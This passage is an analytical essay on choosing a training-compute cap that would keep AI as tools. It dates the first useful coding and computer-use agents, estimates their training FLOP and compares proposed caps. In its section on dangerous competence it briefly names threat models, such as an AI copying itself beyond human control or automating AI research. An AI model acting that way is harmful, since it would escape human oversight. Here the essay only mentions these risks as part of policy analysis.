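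The 70 percent mark has several possible dates. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 64 percent in April 2025 and 75 percent around the release of GPT-5 that August. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 70 percent in May. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached it in February by making many attempts at each problem and picking one. OpenAI had announced about 72 percent for an unreleased version of o3 in December 2024. A regulator interested in training compute would have to decide whether unreleased models count, since a model can exist for months before release.

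If the test is a one-hour time horizon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is roughly at the threshold, according to METR's announcement of the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The first model clearly above an hour is o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues give it 110 minutes, while tdo lists a METR figure of 92. GPT-4o, the model that passes the 33 percent test, falls far short, with a horizon of about nine minutes in METR data reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*.

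| Test | First model to pass | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| 33% on SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| 50% on SWE-bench Verified | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet if 49% is close enough, otherwise Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 or February 2025 |
| 70% on SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with many attempts, or Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 without them | February or May 2025 |
| One-hour horizon at 50% success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet if "approximately" is enough, otherwise o3 | February or April 2025 |
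| One-hour horizon at 80% success | A model later than GPT-5, which managed 25 minutes | After August 2025 |

The first four rows span a year. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so if each of these models was among the largest of its time, the choice of test could change the onset compute by a factor of five.

For a tool-only cap, the best central test is the one-hour horizon at 50 percent success. Someone might pay for an hour-long piece of work, and an hour is above the range where human completion time is a poor measure of difficulty. Requiring 80 percent success would set the cap too high, because an agent that fails half the time is still useful when its user can check the result and try again. The 33 percent score is a reasonable early bound for a regulator who would rather forbid too much than too little.

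### Where agents stood in November 2026

Agents have since gone far beyond all of these thresholds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, down from about seven months over 2019 to 2025. METR needed harder tasks because, as it had warned, its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, even after its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With that set, the confidence interval for a single model could be very wide. Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

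Agents succeed much less often on everyday work. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures suggest that OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a wider gap at 80 percent success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal one.

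Judgment is another weak point. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came close to the bar that earlier models had clearly missed a year before. These shortfalls matter a great deal for forecasting automated research but less for a tool-only cap, because an agent that finishes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour assignments alone already does far more than such a policy would allow.

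### Useful and dangerous competence

An agent can be useful long before it is dangerous. Dangerous here means able to cause or speed up catastrophic harm, for example by automating AI research, developing weapons or copying itself beyond human control. OpenAI originally adopted SWE-bench Verified as one of several measures of such risks, but repairing a calendar is weak evidence of any of them. Kwa and colleagues use a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as a marker for possible catastrophic ability. In November 2026, the horizon of public models still had to grow about sixfold, or between two and three doublings, to reach that marker.

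Automated AI research offers a more direct test. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for it, which Cotra summarizes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how close the company was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, while the company has said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

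The evidence that AI caused the speedup is weaker than the evidence that the speedup happened. METR thinks AI probably drove much of it but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion well enough to base a legal limit on it.

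If Cotra is right, dangerous competence of this kind arrived about a year and a half after the one-hour horizon. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have grown about elevenfold in that time. A cap calibrated to AI research could then be around ten times higher than one calibrated to useful agents, leaving far more room for tools and modest coding agents. That would suit the MIRI authors, but someone who wants AI to remain a tool has to calibrate the cap to useful competence.

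Even people who care only about danger have a reason to prefer the lower calibration as a precaution. A regulator who waits for proof of dangerous competence learns the compute at which it emerges only after a model with that ability exists. By then, the developer may already have used that model to find ways of training the next one with less compute.

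## Training compute of the first useful coding and computer-use agents

Outside estimates suggest that the first useful agents took about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the figure changes very little with the test used to judge usefulness. GPT-4o passed the 33 percent mark on SWE-bench Verified in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly reached the one-hour horizon in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25. The largest training runs grew severalfold over those nine months, but the leading agents came from smaller runs.

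### The estimates

The FLOP figures below come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, except Grok 4's, which comes from a 2026 Epoch AI summary. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from OpenAI's tests for GPT-4o, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4* for three later models. The time horizons are for 50 percent success and come from METR (2026). An asterisk marks horizons from METR's older set of tasks, and a dash marks a missing score.

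| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | Time horizon | Training FLOP | Confidence | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 3.5 minutes | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 33% | 5–6 minutes | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33% | – | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
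| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 49% | – | 3.6 × 10^25, plus the update | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | Unknown | Speculative | None |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | – | – | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Hardware and company statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 61% | 60 minutes | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Stated cost |
| o3 | April 2025 | 62% | 121 minutes | Unknown | Speculative | None |
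| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | – | 75 minutes* | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 71% | 101 minutes | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | – | 109 minutes* | 5 × 10^26 | Not graded | Hardware and company statements |

The scores are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines, and omitting them could shift a score by up to 3.2 percentage points. The time horizons are even less certain. METR's intervals are 58 to 170 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 74 to 201 minutes for o3, which overlap too much to tell with confidence which was the better agent.

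Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 or o3. Both models "reason" at length before answering, which raises their benchmark scores without changing their training compute, so the usual way of estimating compute from scores doesn't work for them. Epoch AI suspects that both took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) lists o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the leading models that took less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would put o3 below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

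More recent estimates add little to the table. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. No known run has overtaken Grok 4, probably because developers disclose so little rather than because growth has stopped.

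### Estimates from hardware, duration and cost

If someone knows how many chips a developer used and for how long, the calculation is simple:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, puts utilization at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

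According to leaked figures reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 312 trillion operations a second each, those chips could perform 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP with no idle time. Allowing for utilization reduces this to 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 is near the bottom of that range.

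Epoch AI rates the reliability of this figure inconsistently. Its list grades the GPT-4 estimate as low-precision, but its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which it defines as having a 90 percent interval of a factor of 31 either way. For GPT-4, that interval would run from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is far too wide if the leak is even roughly right.

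The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of H100 time, based mostly on company statements that Epoch calls vague. The chips could perform 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time at their standard precision, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57 percent utilization. That is above the normal range, although xAI could have reached it by using a less precise number format, which chips process faster, for part of the run. At normal utilization, the total would be between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. All of these totals exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

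A developer's statements about cost give another route. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars, and their formula also works in reverse:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the money buys 15 million chip-hours, which yield 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. But "a few" could mean $20 million or $50 million, and Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00. Combining the assumptions that imply the least compute gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and combining those that imply the most gives 5.9 × 10^25. Epoch AI's own range is somewhat higher, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, with 3.4 × 10^25 near the middle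 on a logarithmic scale.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the most important early candidates. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of both from their benchmark scores, a method called imputation. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating their scores to that compute. It then uses the curve to find how much compute usually goes with the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median of these values across benchmarks. Because newer models get better scores from the same compute, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

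Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. It also removed the three Llama 3 models together. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model removed | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
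| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

In two of the seven results, those for Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model, the method estimates training compute above 10^25 although the true figure was below it. A regulator using benchmark scores to enforce a cap at 10^25 would have wrongly accused both developers of exceeding it.

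If the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is off by the average error, its true training compute could be as low as 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP or as high as 7.9 × 10^25. If the estimate is off by a factor of five, the range widens to between 7 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^26, which includes the two nearest caps.

A deeper problem is that imputation infers a model's training compute from its capability, so using the estimate to work out how much compute a capable agent needs is circular. If Anthropic had trained an equally good model with a third of the compute, its benchmark scores would have been the same and so would the estimate. For this reason, Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude imputed values from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. The circularity is only partial for agentic skill, because the benchmarks Epoch AI uses are mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and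 GPQA, but models that do well on those tests tend to do well as agents too.

This problem would usually make the estimates too high, because developers kept finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. But an estimate can also be too low if a developer uses a lot of compute for little improvement. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, has an imputed figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In its later article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $63 million. Even the $200 million that the same article uses to illustrate GPT-4.5's pre-training would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP at that rate. GPT-4.5 therefore probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, which the method missed because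 the model's scores were disappointing.

Some evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure doesn't depend on benchmarks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the model cost "a few $10M's" to train. The company described its successor's cost the same way, so the implied range is also the same, roughly 0.7 to 6 × 10^25. Amodei also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure is therefore not misleading in the way it would be if Anthropic had trained an expensive model first and then a cheaper one to imitate it. "A few times 10^25" is reasonably secure for this model, but the second digit of 3.6 is unreliable.

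### The first widely available computer-use model

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that developers could direct to operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls it the first frontier model to offer this in public beta. Any developer could use the feature through Anthropic's, Amazon's or Google's service. Companies such as Replit and DoorDash had already tried it on tasks that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps.

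On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model succeeded on 14.9 percent of tasks using only screenshots and the standard limit of 15 steps. Anthropic's 95 percent interval for that score was 11.3 to 18.5 percent, well above the next-best system's 7.8 percent. Since that other system could already use a computer a little, the claim to be first means first among leading models to offer computer use to the public. With 50 steps and a better prompt, the model reached 22 percent, compared with 72 percent for humans.

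Whether this counts as useful depends on the work. With 50 steps, the model completed 41 percent of tasks in professional software, 18 percent of office tasks and 11 percent of tasks that involved several applications. Copying figures from a spreadsheet into a web form is a job of that last kind. Anthropic described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and said the model still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. A regulator who required even half the human success rate would have to choose a later model as the first useful computer-use agent.

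The case for the same release is much stronger in coding. The model solved just under half of SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's own test, but AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, a record compiled by outside researchers, lists a score of 53 percent. If that score is right, the model passes the 50 percent test, and the onset of useful agents does not have to be dated to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then be the first model to pass a demanding coding test. It was also the first leading model that the public could direct to use a desktop, which makes it the best single choice for the onset.

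There are several rivals:

- **GPT-4**, from March 2023, has the earliest date. Its time horizon of three and a half minutes is too short for work that anyone would pay for separately.
- **Claude 3 Opus**, from March 2024, solved 22 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI puts it at 1.6 × 10^25, so a regulator who accepted that score would have to halve the onset compute.
- **GPT-4o** passes the 33 percent test, but its horizon is only five or six minutes.
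- **The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, from June 2024, also scored 33 percent. It has the same training data cutoff as the October version and probably the same pre-trained model underneath, so choosing it would change the date and leave the pre-training compute as it is.
- **o1-preview**, the first version of o1, came out in September 2024. Anthropic reports that its own updated model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, and without a compute figure o1-preview would be no use for setting a cap anyway.
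- **Claude 3.5 Haiku**, which Anthropic announced on the same day as the updated Sonnet, scored 41 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

Of these models, Claude 3.5 Haiku makes a cap hardest to set. It was the smallest model in Anthropic's range and couldn't use a desktop because it couldn't read images at launch, but it was a better coding agent than GPT-4o or the June version of Sonnet. It isn't on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but that doesn't prove it was below that threshold, because there are another 22 models that Epoch AI thinks were below it but can't confidently rule out. So a coding agent trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may have existed within weeks of the first one that passed the 50 percent test.

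### What each cap would have stopped

The lowest of the proposed caps would have stopped every agent in the table. MIRI's proposal and Miotti's 2023 moratorium both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated training compute is 36 times that. Even if the estimate were five times too high, the model would have used about seven times the cap. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would probably have stopped it too. Epoch AI says that until late 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. At that ratio, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's post-training would have taken more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

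A cap at 10^25, the level in the Sanders–Casar bill, would have stopped the first agents as their developers trained them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international agreements on AI, lists another prohibition at this level, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all exceed it by a factor of three to four, but the imputed figures can be off by more than that, and the low end of the cost calculation for both Sonnets is under 10^25. Epoch AI thinks that, besides Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's small reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) were probably below 10^25, so a cap that kept the best agents of 2024 off the market might still have allowed others.

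At 10^26 a cap would have stopped very few. The table has nine models from 2024 and 2025, counting the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one:

| Position relative to 10^26 | Models |
|---|---|
| Estimated below | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Probably below, without a figure | o1, o3 |
| Could be on either side | Claude Opus 4 |
| Above | Grok-3, Grok 4 |

Claude Opus 4's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's point estimate is 1.5 × 10^26, but its reasoning allows anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Including GPT-5, released in August 2025, would add to the uncertainty because Epoch AI says only that it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. The pattern is similar across Epoch AI's full list of 33 models. Epoch AI gives figures for 25 of them, and 23 of those figures are below 10^26, including the doubtful one for GPT-4.5.

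The models that a 10^26 cap would have blocked were not clearly better agents than the ones it would have allowed. On METR's older set of tasks, Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes and o3 had one of 94, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely. The publication Transformer reports that observers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite GPT-4.5's size.

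A dollar limit would have had the same gap. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). By Anthropic's account of its costs, both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been well under that threshold.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have stopped none of the agents in the table. Grok 4, the largest, used half that much compute, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used less than a twenty-seventh. *How to Catch a GPU* also lists a limit of 10^27 under Miotti's name, a thousand times the level of the 2023 moratorium. But both proposals would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25, so regulators would have had a chance to examine most of the early agents before anyone could use them. The FLOP count is not enough to predict whether they would have refused a license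 to a program that fixed about half of the software bugs it was given.

Aguirre's broad counting rule could bring the first agents closer to his cap, because it arguably includes the experiments a developer runs to decide how to train a model. Denain and Wu find that final training runs accounted for about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12 and 23 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If Anthropic's share was like OpenAI's and all of the experiments counted toward one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have used about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. That is only about a third of the cap, and it is surely too high an estimate, because experiments serve several models and usually get fewer operations per dollar than a final run.

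## Pre-training scale and post-training as sources of agentic competence

Until late 2024, about 99 percent of a typical language model's training compute went into pre-training, so a cap on total compute was in practice a cap on pre-training. Such a cap would limit agents if their competence came mainly from pre-training, but if it came mainly from post-training, a developer could still produce an agent by staying under the cap or by starting from a model that someone else had pre-trained. Post-training probably produced most of the sudden gains since 2024, but developers applied it to models that had already had a great deal of pre-training.

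### The October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The October update added computer use to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 33.4 to 49.0 percent, which means it solved about 78 more problems. On TAU-bench, a test of tool use in simulated customer service, its score rose from 62.6 to 69.2 percent on retail tasks and from 36.0 to 46.0 percent on airline tasks.

Anthropic kept the price and speed the same when it updated the model. Both depend heavily on how many parameters a model uses per token, so the model probably did not grow. The company did not disclose the size of either version, how much compute the update took, or whether it included further pre-training. The most likely explanation is more post-training on the same pre-trained model. At the proportion typical at the time, all of the model's post-training would have used about 1 percent of its training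 compute, so a regulator tracking only the total would hardly have noticed the update.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and did better at coding and search, although Epoch AI estimates that it very likely took less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, the reinforcement learning on hard problems that OpenAI introduced with o1.

Epoch AI estimates that this training gives the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. If a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, spending the same $2 million on the new post-training methods would give the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

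OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model, but not that more pre-training had stopped helping. The total saving was also smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

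SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry, reported in January 2026 that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the GPT-4o base model. If that is right, the time horizon rose from five or six minutes for GPT-4o to 121 minutes for o3 without any new pre-training. Some of that twentyfold gain came from inference, since o3 generates more reasoning before it acts.

### Fine-tuning a fixed base: SERA and CoderForge

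Closed companies seldom disclose enough to separate pre-training from post-training, but two open projects do. Both started from Qwen3-32B, a dense open-weight model that Alibaba had already given general post-training. Their only change was to fine-tune it to imitate recorded sessions of a stronger "teacher" model working on a codebase.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive way to produce such sessions. The researchers pick a random function in a working program and tell the teacher that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it. Usually there isn't, so the teacher finds something else to improve, such as a missing edge case. It then describes its change as a programmer's request. In a second session, the teacher is given only that description and tries to reproduce the change. The researchers compare the two versions line by line, without running any tests.

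The researchers can use this comparison to select training sessions, but at the scales they tried, up to 7,400 sessions, unfiltered sessions worked about as well as those in which the second attempt fully reproduced the first. They guess that even a session with a wrong answer demonstrates useful skills, such as finding the right file and turning an instruction into an edit. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught the model how to carry out a task, and that it already had the knowledge of programming.

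Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) describes a more resource-intensive method. The teacher model made 258,134 attempts at 51,201 programming tasks, and Together AI kept the 155,144 attempts that passed the tests.

| | SERA | CoderForge |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Training data | About 25,000 sessions in the released set | 155,144 sessions, 6.7 billion tokens |
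| Cost | $2,000 to beat earlier fully open agents, about $9,000 to reach 50% | $130,000 for the data alone |
| SWE-bench Verified before | 24.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified after | 49.5%, or 54.2% with a longer context | 59.4% |

The same model has two different starting scores because the teams used different scaffolds and context limits. The gains of 25 and 23 points are therefore easier to compare than the final scores.

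CoderForge's best version had gone through its training data a little over three times, so the 6ND formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6.7 × 10^9) × 3.13 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

The teacher's attempts add about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding text it had already processed and stored. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which puts the 32B model at roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Together AI gained 23 points with about a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. SERA needed even less, since its $2,000 version took 40 GPU-days for data and training together. That is at most 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, the total if every chip was an H100 running at full speed.

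These small sums exclude the cost of training the teacher. Shen and colleagues say that the teacher's ability largely limits what a student can learn. At the same context length, the teacher, GLM-4.6, scored 60.8 percent and the student scored 49.5 percent. The exception was a single familiar codebase, the web framework Django, where the student matched its teacher. After 8,000 sessions on Django, at a cost of about $1,300, the student solved 52.2 percent of the Django problems and its teacher, the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, solved 51.2 percent, a difference within measurement error.

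The scores also probably overstate how much general competence the students gained. Together AI warns that its data consists mostly of bug fixes made with one set of tools, and that the model may do worse at building new features. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that a typical SWE-bench Verified repair changes 7 to 10 lines, while the median task in its own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' sessions, changes 181 lines.

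### Time horizon and training compute

To isolate the effect of scale, we need the reverse experiment, which keeps the methods the same and varies the compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines a theory with a test of this kind. It starts from the observation that METR's time horizon and the compute that developers used for training and experiments each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025.

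In their model, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. Methods that are twice as good have the same effect as twice the compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the methods stay the same.

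The next step is to explain the growth of A. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of research, in which better methods come from experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as methods improve. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of total compute, the result is:

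growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Both growth rates were constant over the period, so γ must have been constant too. A constant elasticity means F is a power law, which is a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

The derivation's main strong assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to better methods, which rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve their own methods without more chips. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference: halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The assumption of steady trends matters more. METR's November 2026 update found horizons doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as in the data behind the study. Unless total compute also began to grow about twice as fast, the horizon's growth is no longer proportional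 to that of compute, and methods must have begun to improve faster.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes built in much the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The test covers 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and they report that a single slope explains 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²).

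The estimated slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes between four and five times the compute. A cap at a thousandth of developers' current compute would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 23, if their methods stayed the same and the same slope held over that range.

The line levels off at the top. One reason may be that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. Developers probably kept that ratio closer to constant in the models that METR measured. To correct for the falling ratio, the researchers used a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error from its parameters and data. They calculated the least compute that could have reached each model's predicted error with the best balance of the two. The R²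 rises to 0.949 with those figures on the horizontal axis.

Some of the bend remains, and a curve that allows for diminishing returns fits better still, at 0.972. If the bend is real, a cap near the top of the range reduces agents' competence relatively little, and lowering the cap by each further order of magnitude reduces it more. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from only two model families decisive.

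Under OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows toward 2030, the model forecasts a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. Run backward, the model implies that methods improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 37.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about the same compute to train, but GPT-4o's horizon was five or six minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes. By the same slope, a developer would have needed about 200 times as much compute to get that improvement from scale alone. This factor is a compute-equivalent gain, the amount by which training compute would have to grow to match some other change. The estimate is very uncertain because the slope comes from other models and mostly from other benchmarks. The gain includes the effect of better data as well as better post-training.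 Even so, it is far too large for scale to have been the main difference between the two models.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

Reasoning training initially took little money or compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model. The Decoder, a technology news site, put typical reasoning stages in 2025 at between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The upper figure is less than 1 percent of the compute xAI used for Grok-3.

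Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI increased post-training compute about tenfold between o1 and o3. One estimate is that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months. Developers could then sustain the pace only by expanding their whole compute budget at the same rate, which is why Epoch AI expected growth to slow within about a year.

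By 2026, at least one leading coding agent had received far more compute in later training than in its original pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 percent of that model's compute to Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. The other 15 percent went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 2 had the same base, but Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks to train Composer 2.5. The score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, rose from 61.7 percent for Composer 2 to 69.3 percent for Composer 2.5.

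The 85 percent includes Cursor's continued pre-training on code as well as its reinforcement learning. It may also be a share of chip time rather than of FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of the time generating attempts. If Cursor was counting chip time, and its chips worked half as efficiently as Moonshot's, its share of the FLOP would be about 74 percent.

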